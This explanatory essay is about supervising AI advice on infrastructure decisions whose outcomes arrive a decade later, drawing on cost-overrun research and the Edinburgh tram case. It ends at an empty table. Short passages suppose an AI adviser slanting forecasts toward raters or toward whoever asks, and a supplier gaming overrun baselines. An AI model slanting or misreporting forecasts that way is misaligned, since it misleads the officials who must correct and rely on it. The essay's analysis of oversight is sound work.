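# Supervising AI advice on decisions whose consequences arrive a decade later

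## What a ten-year delay does to supervision

Supervising an adviser means checking the advice against something and correcting the adviser when the check goes badly. The natural check for most advice is its outcome, but the outcomes of large public decisions are slow to arrive. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) puts the usual time from the start of planning to the start of operations at 10 to 15 years, compared with an ordinary election term of four. Human consultants and officials have long worked under this delay. It now applies to AI systems too, because governments have begun trying them on the same work.

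Suppose a transport ministry asks an AI system in 2026 whether to approve a £1 billion rail link that would open in ten years. The system forecasts the cost and the number of passengers, weighs the benefits against the cost, and recommends approval. Officials can read all this the same afternoon, but they won't find out whether the advice was good until 2036 at the earliest.

Existing tools help with work one or two steps before that decision. At the World Bank, Kaiser (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Better Public Investment Outcomes*, proposed a team of AI agents to help finance ministries appraise projects, with people guiding and validating the work. Kaiser also reported that the public sector buys its cost-benefit analyses from outside, and that finance ministries get no real insight into the spreadsheets behind them. In Britain, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation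 Authority (NISTA, 2025) reported on Scout, an AI tool that reads project documents before a review. NISTA says Scout halves reviewers' preparation time and is over 90% accurate in mimicking human judgement about which lines of enquiry to pursue. The accuracy figure measures agreement with reviewers, not how the projects turn out. Officials have tried Scout in reviews of 11 major projects, according to *Unlocking the potential of major projects' data*, a civil service case study from the Analysis Function. The case study describes the tool as in operation, but NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects* still lists it as in testing.

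### The ordinary loop: advice, outcome, score, adjustment

Weather forecasters are the usual example of advisers who get corrected. They give a probability of rain, the next day is wet or dry, somebody scores the forecast, and they adjust. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity. The truth should have fallen outside those ranges 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their ranges missed about as often as they should. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and to feedback after every forecast.

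A common score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A system that gives the rail link a 70% chance of staying within budget scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the difference is squared, a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and announces $q$ has an expected score of $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which is lowest at $q=p$. Shading the forecast up or down therefore worsens the forecaster's score on average, provided that the forecast is eventually scored.

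Developers often train language models without waiting for real-world outcomes, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. A single rating takes minutes, and a full round of rating and training takes days or weeks instead of a decade. But an official who rates the advice on the rail link has to judge the memo without knowing how the decision will have turned out by 2036.

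### What the delay breaks

The most obvious loss is in the number of outcomes. A weather forecaster gets 365 a year, while a ministry that approves five large projects a year gets five, starting a decade from now. Rejected projects produce none, and many finished projects produce none that anyone can use, because nobody planned to measure the results. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) examined all 227 projects in the British government's major projects portfolio, which together cost £834 billion. It found robust evaluation plans for 34% of them, and robust plans for judging value for money for only 17%. This was an improvement on 2019, when only 8% of the spending had good plans for measuring impact. The government has since tightened the rules, and by May 2026 every major project had to have a plan, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress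 report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). The next full audit is due by March 2028. Even when a project has a plan, someone still has to carry out the evaluation. Among reopened British railway lines, ReindustrialiseUK's *The Costs and Benefits of Restoring Former Railway Corridors* identifies only one whose ratio of benefits to costs anyone recalculated from actual figures, and both the method and the price base had changed between the two calculations.

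The world also changes during those ten years. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data, because the relevant outcomes are in the distant future. Their example was a forecast of England's share of the world market in personalised urban transport in the year 2000. They also noticed that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and will explain, if pressed, that their forecasts don't apply in a war or a depression, which is a large exemption over ten years. If passenger numbers collapse because people have started working from home, the ministry has to decide whether the adviser forecast badly or was unlucky, and one project doesn't provide enough evidence to tell.

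By the time the consequences of a decision arrive, the AI system that advised on it is usually no longer in use. Advice given in 2016 and judged in 2026 would have come from a system older than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Officials would gain nothing by retraining that system. They might still learn something about the method that produced it, much as a consultancy's poor record counts against it after its staff have all left. But this depends on the system's successors having come from the same method, which is doubtful for AI.

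Finally, the advice can change the outcome used to judge it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, quotes a saying from the construction business that reserves get spent simply because they are there. Suppose the system forecasts £1.4 billion, the ministry budgets that amount, and the contractors spend it all. The forecast then looks perfect, and nobody can tell whether the contractors would have built the same railway for £1.2 billion on a tighter budget. Conversely, a warning about tunnelling costs may lead engineers to redesign the route, so that the costs never appear and the warning looks mistaken.

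### How long a bias can hide

A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, divided by the estimated cost, all in constant prices. The estimate used, fixed at a named date, is called the baseline. If the ministry approves the rail link at £1 billion and it ends up costing £1.3 billion in the same prices, the overrun is 30%. If the baseline is instead a revised estimate of £1.2 billion made two years later, the overrun is 8%.

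Now suppose that the AI system's estimates are too low, so that overruns average 20%. Single projects scatter widely around that average. A standard deviation of 40 percentage points is a fair assumption, since Flyvbjerg reports 38.4 for rail. An auditor wants to show that the average error is not zero, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of catching a bias of this size. The number of completed projects required is

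$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 40}{20}\right)^2=5.6^2\approx 31.4$$

or 32 in whole projects. (The 1.96 and the 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.) At five decisions a year the ministry needs a little over six years to make 32 of them, and the last one takes another ten to open. The verdict comes in about year sixteen. If the ministry kept the same system all that time, it would by then have taken some 80 decisions on advice with the same fault.

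The answer depends heavily on the size of the bias, because halving the bias quadruples the number of projects:

| Average bias (percentage points) | Completed projects required | Verdict, at five decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | about year 12 |
| 20 | 32 | about year 16 |
| 10 | 126 | about year 35 |

Many ministries can consult the same AI model at once. If fifty of them pooled their results, they would make 32 decisions in about seven weeks instead of six years, but they would still have to wait ten years to see how the railways turned out.

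The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent, and pooling makes this less plausible. Projects approved in the same few weeks face the same steel prices and the same recession. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.02, the auditor needs 83 projects instead of 32. Above roughly 0.03, no number of projects is enough, because the uncertainty from the shared shock does not average out. The formula also assumes that the average behaves as a bell curve would predict, but cost overruns have fatter tails than that, which makes the problem worse. Real projects are not all equally correlated, and decisions spread over many years would have less in common. Even so, sixteen years is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

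The figure is also for costs, which governments at least tend to record. It is harder to determine whether the railway was worth building. If only 17% of projects yield a usable answer, and 32 answers are again enough, reaching a verdict at five approvals a year would take nearly half a century.

### Honest error and deliberate error

A bias of 20 points can come about in two quite different ways, and the test above can't tell them apart.

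Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules or larger benefits than experience warrants. Its best-known form is the planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky named in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many deadlines. Wishful thinking could explain some of this, but the error often persists when people are penalized for underestimating.

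Their explanation was about which evidence planners use. A planner taking the inside view forecasts from the details of the case at hand. Late deliveries, strikes and freak weather can each delay a building, but each is unlikely enough to leave out of the plan. With ten independent hazards that each have a 7% chance of occurring, there is a 52% chance that at least one will. A planner taking the outside view forecasts only from how long similar projects have usually taken.

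Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague asked one member, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He already knew this when he made his own guess, which was in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

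Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of a forecast to get a project approved or a contract won. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 234 rail and road projects in which "deliberately slanted forecasts" came up as a main cause of wrong traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and for none of the roads. They explain the gap largely by money. Rail projects compete with one another for discretionary grants, so a modest forecast can lose a city its railway, whereas road funds typically arrive as a block. They also note that governments build roads more often and so have more chances to learn. Their scheme sorts forecasters by both conditions:

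| | Frequent, clear feedback | Rare or slow feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain by misleading** | Weather forecasters: little error of either kind | Owners of small firms: honest optimism |
| **Much to gain by misleading** | Games companies announcing release dates: deception | Urban railways: both |

The rail link belongs in the bottom right corner, where the two kinds of error are hard to separate. The Sydney Opera House, for example, was first budgeted at 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, says that the published budget was an eighth of the real one and that politicians chose it to get the building approved. By his account, the true overrun was about 100% and "the rest was politics". He is hardly neutral, but nobody could work out from the two cost figures alone how much of the overrun came from each kind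 of error.

Honest optimists and strategic forecasters need different remedies. An honest optimist has good reason to welcome statistics on past projects, and the ministry can also correct the estimates by adding an uplift, a percentage that brings the chance of an overrun down to a chosen level. The same uplift may achieve nothing against a strategic forecaster. Suppose the true cost is £1.2 billion, the promoter claims £1 billion, and the ministry starts adding 20%. A promoter who needs the total to be £1 billion now claims £833 million. Flyvbjerg's remedies for this situation change the incentives through independent review, making forecasters carry the financial risk of their forecasts, and, in bad cases, professional or even criminal penalties.

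It isn't clear which treatment an AI adviser needs. Training on the ratings of people who want projects approved could slant its forecasts without anyone intending it, and a fine wouldn't deter a model. The ministry can perhaps set aside intent and check whether the forecasts change with the incentives. If a system gives the promoter one cost estimate and the treasury another, an uplift calculated from the promoter's estimate will be wrong for the treasury's.

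### Forecast, recommendation and reasoning

The ministry received a forecast, a recommendation and an argument connecting them, and any of these can be good while the others are bad. Suppose the system forecast that the railway would cost £1 billion and bring £2 billion of benefits. If the benefits arrive as forecast but the cost is £1.4 billion, the forecast was poor, but approving the railway may well have been right because it still returned more than it cost. Even if both figures prove exact, the recommendation was bad if a bus network would have brought £3 billion of benefits for the same money.

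Forecasts are the easiest of the three to score, given time. Scoring a recommendation is harder because somebody has to estimate what would have happened under the alternative, and the bus network doesn't exist. The score also depends on what the minister wanted. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British appraisal guidance, most recently updated in October 2026, treats appraisal as advice on the options for reaching objectives that somebody else has set. A minister who wants to reconnect a declining town may reasonably accept a lower return than one who wants shorter journeys.

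Officials can examine the system's reasoning on the day it gives its advice. They can check whether it counted a benefit twice, or whether it looked at comparable railways. These checks are very useful when the alternative is to wait until 2036, but they depend on the people making them. Kahneman and Tversky found that experts share many of the biases of laymen, and that such errors remain compelling even to people who know about them. An official who takes the inside view of the rail link will find nothing odd in a memo written from the same view. A tool tested on how closely it matches that official's judgement presumably won't flag the memo either.

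## The 258-project cost dataset and the dispute over what counts as an overrun

Officials can get around the blind spots they share with their advisers by setting the memo aside and checking how similar estimates turned out. In the best-known study of this kind, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects. Researchers have argued about the study ever since, and much of the dispute is over which of a project's many estimates to compare with its actual cost.

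### How the researchers built the dataset

Collecting the data took four years. The researchers considered every project for which they could get both an estimate and a final cost, so the sample reflects who kept records and was willing to share them. They found 343 projects and rejected 85. They rejected 27 because they could not establish that the figures were reliable, 12 because they dated from before 1915, a period with no usable price index, and 46 because someone had calculated the overrun before construction was complete.

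The 258 remaining projects were worth $90 billion in total at 1995 prices. They were in 20 countries and opened between 1927 and 1998. The average project was worth $349 million, well below the threshold of about US$1 billion for a megaproject.

The researchers used the estimate at the time of the decision to build as their baseline, because they wanted to know whether the people approving these projects had good information. Where that estimate was missing, they used the nearest one available, usually a later one, which tends to make the overrun look smaller.

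| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The researchers found no significant trend in underestimation over time, either in the 111 projects with a known decision year or in the 246 with a known completion year. They concluded that underestimation was of the same order as 10, 30 and 70 years before, and that nobody seemed to be learning.

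That is more than the test can support. The data rule out an end to underestimation, but not a moderate improvement. Overruns vary so much that a simple comparison of the earlier and later halves of the 111 projects would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it were about 20 percentage points or more. With 246 projects, the fall would have to be about 14 points. The researchers' own test may be somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed a fall in the average overrun from 28% to 18%.

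### Fat tails

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, mention larger successors to the dataset, with 806 and 2,062 projects, and report that the original results held up in both. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the owners of the data often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Other kinds of project can have much larger overruns than transport. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, cite average overruns of 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games, and a range from 1% to 238% across 25 types of project.

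Averages like these need care because cost overruns have fat tails, with extreme values far more common than in a bell curve. If overruns followed a bell curve with the 2002 mean and standard deviation, about one project in 200,000 would overrun by 200% or more. The Suez Canal overran by that much even against the estimate from the year before construction began, and the Sydney Opera House overran by 1,400%.

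Suppose that 99 projects each overrun by 20% and the hundredth overruns by 1,400%. The average is

$$\frac{99\times 20+1400}{100}=33.8\%$$

so a single project has raised it by almost 14 points, while the median is still 20%. In a sample of 20 projects, the same disaster would lift the average to 89%.

If each of the hundred projects had an estimate of £1 billion, a ministry that deleted the opera house as an outlier and budgeted for overruns of 20% would end up £13.8 billion short. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make this complaint about the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which removed 56 of the 542 projects in one of its datasets, more than a tenth and a large share to treat as outliers.

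### Is the sample representative?

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the 2002 paper in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied, accusing them of statistical ineptitude. The two sides also have some real disagreements beyond the insults.

One dispute is over whether the 258 projects represent the world's transport projects. The critics said they did not, and that a proper sample would have needed 383. The reply is right that the figure of 383 is a mistake, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the population. An opinion poll in Iceland needs about as many respondents as one in the United States. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative, and statistical significance doesn't correct for that.

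The 2002 paper conceded that its sample was probably unrepresentative. It argued that the true overruns were likely to be worse, because managers with bad records have reason to withhold their data, and those who answer questionnaires can choose the most flattering pair of figures. This is plausible, but selection can also make overruns look worse than they are. The critics cited five American highway studies as better evidence, and according to the reply, two of those five had deliberately sought out projects with overruns. Public auditors presumably also look where they expect trouble, and the 2002 sample drew on several auditors' reports.

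Settling this factual dispute would take a complete register of projects, but there is little doubt that cost estimates tend to be too low. In one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian transport projects overran.

### One railway, three overruns

The critics also wanted to measure overruns from the contract award instead of the decision to build, because the design is firmer by then and the estimate usually higher. Defenders of the dataset replied that contract award is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that judging what decision-makers knew requires measuring from the decision to build. So far this is a dispute about definitions, and both measurements can be correct.

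The difference can be very large. The rail link in the earlier example was approved at £1 billion and finished for £1.3 billion. Suppose a minister had first announced it in a speech at £700 million and the contractors had signed for £1.2 billion, with all figures in the same year's prices.

| Baseline | Estimate | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | £0.7 billion | 86% |
| Decision to build | £1.0 billion | 30% |
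| Contract award | £1.2 billion | 8% |

Averages from Swedish projects show the same thing. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 investments through the national plans of 2010 to 2022. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first entry in the plan and when it was ready to start, although the increase was 20% or less for half of the projects. Eliasson also examined 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022. Their final costs exceeded the estimates at the government's go-ahead by only 4% on average.

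The Swedish National Audit Office's *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021) had concluded that the Transport Administration systematically underestimates costs. The auditors were comparing costs with what planners had expected from the start, so their verdict is compatible with Eliasson's 4%. (Eliasson has a post at the Transport Administration as well as at a university, which is worth knowing when reading the kinder number.)

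Which of the two Swedish figures answers Flyvbjerg and colleagues' question depends on when the government commits to a project. Formally, it decides at the go-ahead, but Eliasson reports that a project almost never leaves the national plan once it is in. Each revision usually drops fewer than a handful, and often none. If entering the plan is what commits the government, then the early estimate informed the decision, and the overrun is at least about 60%, not 4%. The 2018 reply concedes that the real decision often comes well before the formal one, and that overruns measured from that earlier decision are typically much larger. So part of the baseline dispute is factual after all, since it depends on when ministers could still have said no.

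Even in constant prices, the size of an overrun depends on the price index used. Eliasson adjusted costs with an index of construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation. If a project's cost rose exactly in line with construction prices between the 2010 and 2022 plans, the project would show no overrun on that index, but an overrun of about 20% after adjusting for general inflation.

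### When the project itself changes

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that projects are deliberately changed between approval and completion, so the approved and final costs are for different things. The 2002 paper had already addressed this objection, using the example of the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles that gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after approval. It argued that promoters often leave such items out until they have approval, then add them gradually.

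Costs can rise because a project grows to provide more than was planned or because its first estimate left out necessary work, and an overrun percentage can't distinguish the two. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) describes a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, where costs rose by about 350% on average in the early planning phase and by about 45% during implementation. One began as the upgrade of an old ski jump and grew into two new hills and a large arena for the 2007 Skiing World Cup. Another was the Oslo Opera House, whose first estimate excluded the necessary changes to the surrounding roads. The roads later became a separate project and cost more than the opera house.

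The 2018 reply accepts that changes of scope raise costs but argues that the root cause is bias, because planners keep failing to allow for such changes. Which cause to call the root is largely a matter of definition. But testing whether planners leave out changes they should have expected from past projects requires records of what each change cost. Eliasson found that Swedish project files at best list what planners added or removed, and rarely give the cost.

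### Error, lie or selection

The most contentious claim in the 2002 paper was that lying best explained the errors in cost estimates. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest errors would scatter around zero and shrink with experience, whereas the actual errors went mostly one way and did not seem to shrink. They rejected optimism as a primary cause because they thought a whole profession was unlikely to keep fooling itself for 70 years, but they acknowledged that their case was not final proof. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy, and by 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues were describing delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

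*Optimism bias in project appraisal* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) points out a simpler problem with the inference. Suppose a ministry is considering ten railways, each of which would really cost £1 billion. Its estimators are honest and right on average, but imprecise, so five estimates come out at £0.8 billion and five at £1.2 billion. The ministry builds the five that look cheap, and every one of them overruns by 25%, even though nobody lied or was optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it doesn't fade with experience unless the estimates become more precise.

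The example shows that a one-sided pattern of errors can't prove deception. It doesn't show that selection explains the actual 28% overrun, and Eliasson doesn't claim to know how much of it does. There is some separate evidence of deception. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American officials and consultants who said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, and Flyvbjerg's team later heard similar accounts from other planners. Wachs acknowledged that most of this evidence was circumstantial. It establishes that some forecasters lie, but not how much of the overrun is due to lying.

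More recent work tends to treat bias and error as joint causes. In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled" and point to a 2022 article by Ika, Love and Pinto, which argues that the two together explain more than either does alone. The review's authorship suggests that the camps have moved closer, since Cantarelli signed the 2018 reply and Pinto was Love's co-author on the 2022 article. Eliasson also combines the two explanations, arguing that early estimates are unavoidably uncertain and that politics and psychology then stop anybody from reconsidering the projects that turn out expensive.

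Progress in understanding the causes of overruns has been slow, partly because of how researchers study them. Of the 108 papers that Andalib and Mills reviewed in depth, 61% relied on asking people in the industry to rate or rank possible causes. These surveys measure what the industry believes about overruns, and a forecaster who slanted an estimate is unlikely to report that as a cause.

### Overruns as training labels

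A developer who wanted an AI system to forecast costs would naturally train it on records like these. For each past project, the input is what officials knew at the time, and the label is the overrun the system should learn to predict. The size of that overrun depends on the baseline it is measured from, so the choice of baseline determines what the system learns.

Suppose the training records all measure overruns from contract award, and the railways in them overrun by 8% on average. If somebody asks the system about the rail link on the day of the minister's speech, it adds 8% to £700 million and forecasts £756 million for a railway that will cost £1.3 billion. The developer may not notice the problem, because the system does well when tested on other records of the same kind.

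Mixing baselines is arguably worse. If the Swedish records start at the go-ahead and the British ones at the first announcement, the system will learn that Swedish estimates are far more accurate, when much of the difference comes from the baselines. This is easy to fix for new projects. Officials can store every estimate with its date, its price index and a description of what it covers, and the developer can make the system state which estimate it is correcting. These records also make it harder to cheat by measuring the overrun from the latest revision, which would cut the rail link's figure from 30% to 8% without lowering its cost. Anyone judged on the overrun, including the supplier of an AI adviser, has an incentive to do this.

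Missing figures need as much attention as wrong ones. The Grattan Institute had no early costs for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of them had overrun early on, which it acknowledged might understate the problem. Most of the early labels in the resulting file are assumptions, and a model trained on it could not distinguish them from recorded data.

Fat tails also make the choice of training objective matter. A system trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average overrun, while one trained to minimise absolute error learns the median. For Eliasson's early Swedish estimates, the first system would add nearly 60% and the second no more than 20%. A treasury paying for the whole programme needs the average, but a developer could easily give it the median without anyone having discussed the choice.

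Flyvbjerg and colleagues were right to reject the 46 projects whose overruns were calculated before their costs were final. But leaving out unfinished projects can also distort the labels. Imagine ten railways approved in 2016, of which seven have opened by 2026 with an average overrun of 15%. The other three are still under construction and will end up 80% over. A developer collecting labels in 2026 would find an average overrun of 15%, but the final average for all ten will be 34.5%. Slow projects probably tend to have larger overruns, though not always.

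Cancelled projects never get a final cost. This hardly matters in Sweden so far, because cancellations are rare there. However, Eliasson's main recommendation is that governments investigate more projects than they intend to build and cancel those that turn out badly. This seems sensible, but a government that did so would remove from its records the projects whose early estimates were most wrong. An AI adviser trained on the completed projects would then rate early estimates as fairly reliable. Keeping the full history of estimates for cancelled projects would help, although the last estimate before cancellation is still not an actual cost.

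An adviser trained only on built projects would also misjudge the proposals that a ministry rejects. Of the ten imaginary railways, the five that the ministry built overran by 25%, so the adviser would add 25% to every estimate. It would forecast £1.5 billion for the five rejected railways, which were estimated at £1.2 billion but would have cost £1 billion. The 25% correction fits only projects that have passed the same selection, so it would stop fitting once the ministry used the adviser's forecasts to choose what to build.

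## Edinburgh's tram and reference class forecasting

British transport planners have used reference class forecasting (RCF) since 2004, without any help from AI. RCF corrects an estimate using the distribution of errors in comparable completed projects. Officials can use it to challenge an estimate on the day they receive it, years before anyone knows the final cost. A tram line in Edinburgh was the first project to use the British figures. The correction was in the right direction, but the tram's promoter reduced it to zero over the next three years.

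### From past overruns to an uplift

The planner first chooses the reference class, a set of completed projects similar to the new one. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough for a fair comparison. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 projects.

Next, the planner works out each project's overrun and sorts the results. To keep the arithmetic short, take an invented class of ten railways with overruns of −5%, 5%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 42%, 48%, 57%, 75% and 130%. The ministry then decides how much risk of an overrun it will accept. If it accepts 20%, it needs the figure that eight of the ten railways stayed within, which is 57%. That is the uplift. If $E$ is the estimate, $r$ is the acceptable risk and $F(x)$ is the share of the class with an overrun of $x$ or less, the budget is

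$$B=E\,(1+F^{-1}(1-r))$$

For the £1 billion rail link, this gives £1.57 billion. That is the P80, the cost the project has an 80% chance of not exceeding. A ministry willing to accept a 50% chance of overrunning would add 30% instead and budget £1.3 billion, the P50. Nobody has to guess what will go wrong, because the figures already include problems such as strikes and bad ground, as far as they affected the earlier railways.

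The first official curves came from Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, which he prepared with the consultancy COWI for the Department for Transport. Flyvbjerg's class of 46 railways gave uplifts of 40% for a 50% risk of overrun, 57% for a 20% risk and 68% for a 10% risk. The corresponding figures from 172 roads were 15%, 32% and 45%. (Anyone checking Flyvbjerg's later worked example will find a £300 million metro raised to £504 million for a 20% risk. It should be £471 million. The printed figure matches the uplift for a 10% risk.)

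### Edinburgh Line 2 in 2004

The City of Edinburgh Council planned its trams through a company it owned, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (later tie). In October 2004 a committee of the Scottish Parliament commissioned an outside check from the engineering firm Arup, which produced the *Edinburgh Tram Line 2 Review of Business Case* (2004).

The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism bias, for a total of about £320 million. As Flyvbjerg recounts, Arup went back to the base cost and applied the new rail uplifts to that:

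$$255\times 1.40=357\qquad 255\times 1.57\approx 400$$

Line 2 needed £357 million for even odds of staying within budget, and £400 million to bring the risk of an overrun down to 20%. On these figures, the promoter's total of £320 million was more likely than not to prove too low. (Adding 57% to that total would have counted the allowance twice and given about £502 million.) Arup thought even £400 million was probably too low, because the uplifts came from estimates made at the decision to build and Line 2 had not yet reached an outline business case.

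In its *Response to letter of 26 October* (2004), tie welcomed Arup's conclusion that the company's financial case was reasonable and robust for a project at that stage. The company had grounds to say so, since Arup had also found that the promoter seemed to have prepared the estimate rigorously. But planners can prepare an estimate carefully and still get a figure that similar projects have usually exceeded.

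### How the uplift disappeared

According to *Chapter 21* of Lord Hardie's Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, tie ignored the new rail figures in its draft business case of 2005 and used an older set of categories, which the consultancy Mott MacDonald had compiled for the Treasury in 2002. It classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category based on three road projects that carried an uplift of up to 44%. The category for unusual engineering, which Flyvbjerg considered correct, carried an uplift of up to 66%.

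The available funding exceeded the base cost by 54%. An uplift of 44% fitted within that margin, but 57% or 66% did not. The company said that Mott MacDonald's own staff had advised it on the category. But the company's risk manager also told the inquiry that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system" or alarm funders. This is close to direct evidence that the reference class was chosen to produce the uplift the project needed.

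The company, tie, then cut the 44% to 24%, arguing that it was managing its risks well. The staff member responsible for each risk judged how far the precautions had dealt with it, and tie averaged these judgements. The company told its funders that it was more than 95% certain of staying within the money available. The official rail data implied about a 20% risk of exceeding it, four times what the company had admitted.

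The final business case of December 2007 no longer included the optimism allowance. tie relied instead on a quantitative risk analysis, in which staff list what could go wrong, give each item a probability and a range of costs, and have a computer simulate many possible outcomes. The analysis put the P90 at 15% above the construction cost, compared with about 70% in the official rail data. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the simulation looks objective but is built from the staff's own judgements, so any optimism in them carries over into the results.

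The company defended the switch by arguing that planning for a P90 was stricter than the official formula for that stage, which was the average simulated risk plus 6% of the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that the formula required £72.6 million (£38.6 million plus £34.0 million), while tie's P90 was £51.6 million.

It would be unfair to blame tie for all of this, though. Even £72.6 million is only about 14% of the base cost, so a promoter who followed the formula exactly would still have been far below the rail curve. If anyone had applied the 57% uplift to the final base estimate of £449 million, councillors would have seen a figure of £705 million beside their £545 million of funding when they voted.

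### What opened, and what it cost

The line that opened differs slightly from the one Arup assessed. According to the route descriptions in the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 1*, Line 2 was to run from Newbridge, west of the city, past the airport to St Andrew Square in the centre. Line 1 was a separate loop through the northern districts. The council later reorganised the two lines into phases and approved a first phase from the airport through the centre to Newhaven, on the coast. The line that opened in May 2014, almost three years late, ran from the airport to York Place, just beyond St Andrew Square. It therefore covered most of Line 2, without the Newbridge end, and a few hundred metres of Line 1.

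The costs below come from Flyvbjerg's account of 2004, the final business case and the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25*.

| Figure | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arup's P80, 2004 | Newbridge to St Andrew Square | £400m |
| Final business case, 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | £498m |
| Council's budget, 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | £545m |
| Hardie's best estimate of the cost | Airport to York Place | £836m |
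| The same plus the planned cost of an extension | Airport to Newhaven | over £1,043m |

Comparing £836 million with £400 million would exaggerate how far Arup's estimate fell short. Hardie's total includes borrowing costs, a pension deficit and compensation to businesses. Tie had also spent money on the stretch to Newhaven that it didn't build, and prices had risen. But the main construction contract alone came to £427 million, excluding the trams and the work to move most pipes and cables. Line 2 would probably have exceeded its P80, as one project in five is expected to.

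Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the tram's overrun at 52% in real terms. That figure may be rougher than it sounds, because the council's early projection of £776 million is also 52% above the £512 million budget at contract signing, with no adjustment for inflation or for the missing track. If it is right, the overrun was statistically ordinary, since it falls between the uplifts that would leave a rail project with a 50% and a 20% risk of exceeding its budget. In their class of 63 light railways, an overrun had to reach 143% to count as an outlier, and 6% of the projects did.

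Hardie's explanation of the overrun centres on when tie signed the construction contract and on what terms. He considered tie's original plan sensible, which was to finish the design and move the underground pipes and cables before signing. But tie signed with neither job finished, on terms that left it paying for the consequences. In one 700-metre stretch of street, workers later found 302 utilities still in the way after the contractor had supposedly cleared it. RCF could not have predicted this, and adding an uplift to the estimate would not have fixed it. Hardie thought that an honest figure might have prompted closer checks, a different contract or a shorter route, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

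The council finished the route to Newhaven in 2023. It obtained a reference class forecast for this extension from Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that now holds Flyvbjerg's database, and The Herald reports that the business case included £50 million for optimism bias. British Trams Online's *Edinburgh Trams Inquiry report finally released* describes the extension as free of big overruns or major delays. That is encouraging, but the city had also just learned a lot about building trams, and we can't tell from one success whether the forecast or that experience explains it.

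### British rules and the 2020 evidence

In 2003 the Treasury told appraisers to correct for optimism using data from past projects. From August 2004, local authorities seeking government money for transport schemes had to take account of the new uplifts to cost estimates. Cantarelli and colleagues describe Britain as the first European government to make reference class forecasting compulsory for transport, followed soon after by Denmark. Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, planners must still base the adjustment for optimism on statistics from similar projects.

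Under guidance from 2006, the rail uplift fell as a project advanced, from 66% at the outset to 40% once planners had chosen an option and 6% at detailed design. Flyvbjerg and Budzier object that the 40% came from estimates made at the final decision to build, so it belonged at the detailed design stage, where planners were adding 6%.

The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) contains new figures from Oxford Global Projects, all for the full business case, the stage at which ministers decide to build.

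| | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | P50 uplift, 2004 → 2020 | P80 uplift, 2004 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
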